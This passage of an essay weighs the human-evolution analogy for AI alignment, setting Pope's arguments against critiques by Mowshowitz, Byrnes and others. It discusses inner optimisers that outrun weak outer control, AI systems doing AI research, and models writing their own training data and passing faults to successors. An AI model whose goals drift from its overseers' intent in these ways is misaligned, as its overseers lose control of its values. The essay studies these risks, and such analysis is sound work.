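Pope's second condition is that the mechanism is absent from AI development. To reproduce it, he writes, developers would have to create a learning process whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this as foolish as the landmines. Earlier attempts to train one learner inside another used far smaller ratios. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner computation.

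Mowshowitz asks why the ratio has to be in the billions, or why the creation has to be deliberate. It would be enough for the inner process to be better at the relevant tasks and for the outer one to control it too weakly. Long reasoning in today's models is closer to Pope's description than anything he discussed in 2023. If a training step uses 512 answers, as DeepSeek's did, and each answer is 10,000 tokens long (a made-up figure for illustration), the model produces about 5 million tokens between weight updates. Unlike natural selection, though, training can adjust the model based on everything it wrote during the step, and the model doesn't start from nothing each time.

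Pope always accepted that AI might advance very fast by other routes, including AI systems doing AI research. That was still a prospect when he and Mowshowitz wrote, but by late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research.

Pope expected this route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because AI development has no huge amount of lost learning to recover. Each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little. Humans would gain far more if a thousand equally large generations began to save everything they learned.

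This is a good argument about wasted computation, but AI systems doing research can speed up progress without recovering any of that computation. Mowshowitz points out that many copies of a system with human research ability, working at the speed of a computer, could accelerate the field by orders of magnitude. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to humans who work out how to teach other humans, which was part of the cultural leap. The comparison is fair as far as speed goes, but people can now observe directly whether AI is accelerating its own development, and a parallel with the Stone Age adds little to those observations.

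The effect on goals is harder to observe. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI abilities, and expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings, even though the advances' developers had not tried to keep the techniques working. His prediction excluded methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and he wanted researchers to test pairings like the ones he listed. Mowshowitz accepts that this is some good news, since the result could have been worse. But all eleven advances produced systems of broadly similar ability, and Soares's prediction is about systems well beyond that level.

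Pope was more worried about AI systems that choose or write their own training data, because he thinks a model's values come much more from its data than from its design. This route is also the closest to human culture. Anthropic already uses it successfully. In *Teaching Claude Why*, most of the improvement came from having Claude rewrite the advice. But a model that writes lessons for its successor can also pass on its faults, and small faults could add up over many rounds. AI research by AI systems makes the absence of human evolution's mechanism less reassuring, even though it doesn't bring that mechanism back.

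### One person's learning as a precedent

Pope's preferred precedent is how a single person comes to value things. In 2022 he gave it 60 per cent of the weight, against 4 per cent for evolution. A lifetime of learning changes the brain directly, as gradient descent changes a network, and brains and networks both have far more adjustable connections than a genome has genes. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, whereas they have to reconstruct the pressures on our ancestors from fossils and artefacts.

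Human learning supports a more moderate forecast than human evolution does. Pope thinks a dog lover who gained great power would be unlikely to turn against dogs. He grants that the result would depend on the person, and that many people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds.

The billions of people whom Pope counts as evidence share nearly the same reward circuitry, so they are not billions of independent cases. A very large group whose members have a correlation of ρ with one another provides about as much information as 1/ρ independent cases. If ρ were 0.5, eight billion people would count as two. Human lives are therefore good evidence about how different experiences shape minds with human drives, but much weaker evidence about minds with other drives.

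The evidence from human learning is not all reassuring, either. Byrnes replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives humans their drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today. Ev wanted people to explore their surroundings, but finds them exploring video games indoors and taking drugs to weaken the hunger Ev gave them. Byrnes observes that although most individuals don't want to take cocaine, cultures with enough time and technology seem to drift towards things that trigger people's drives more directly. Ev resembles a company that designs rewards on purpose more closely than natural selection does, but the story relies on the same single human history, so it clarifies the worry without adding evidence for it.

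Pope didn't regard human learning as especially informative. In a footnote to his 2023 essay, he says only that it is easily more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar. By then he had shifted much of his argument to results from machine learning. This was sensible, because an experiment on a trained network has the right kind of optimiser and can be repeated with one thing changed, which neither human precedent allows. In the LessWrong discussion, the critic similarly argues that a little knowledge of how networks learn makes the evolutionary analogy unnecessary, while a defender doubts that anyone knows enough yet. That doubt applies most strongly to systems far more capable than the ones researchers can test.

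In a footnote to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against ranking language models at the level of an insect, a lizard or a small mammal, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. They think specific, narrow analogies can help intuition if used carefully. Their warning is about comparisons of ability, but their reason applies equally to comparisons of goals. They believe the differences make AI more dangerous than the human case suggests. That may be true, but the support for it has to come from what gradient descent does, because the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about AI from the human outcome, in either direction.
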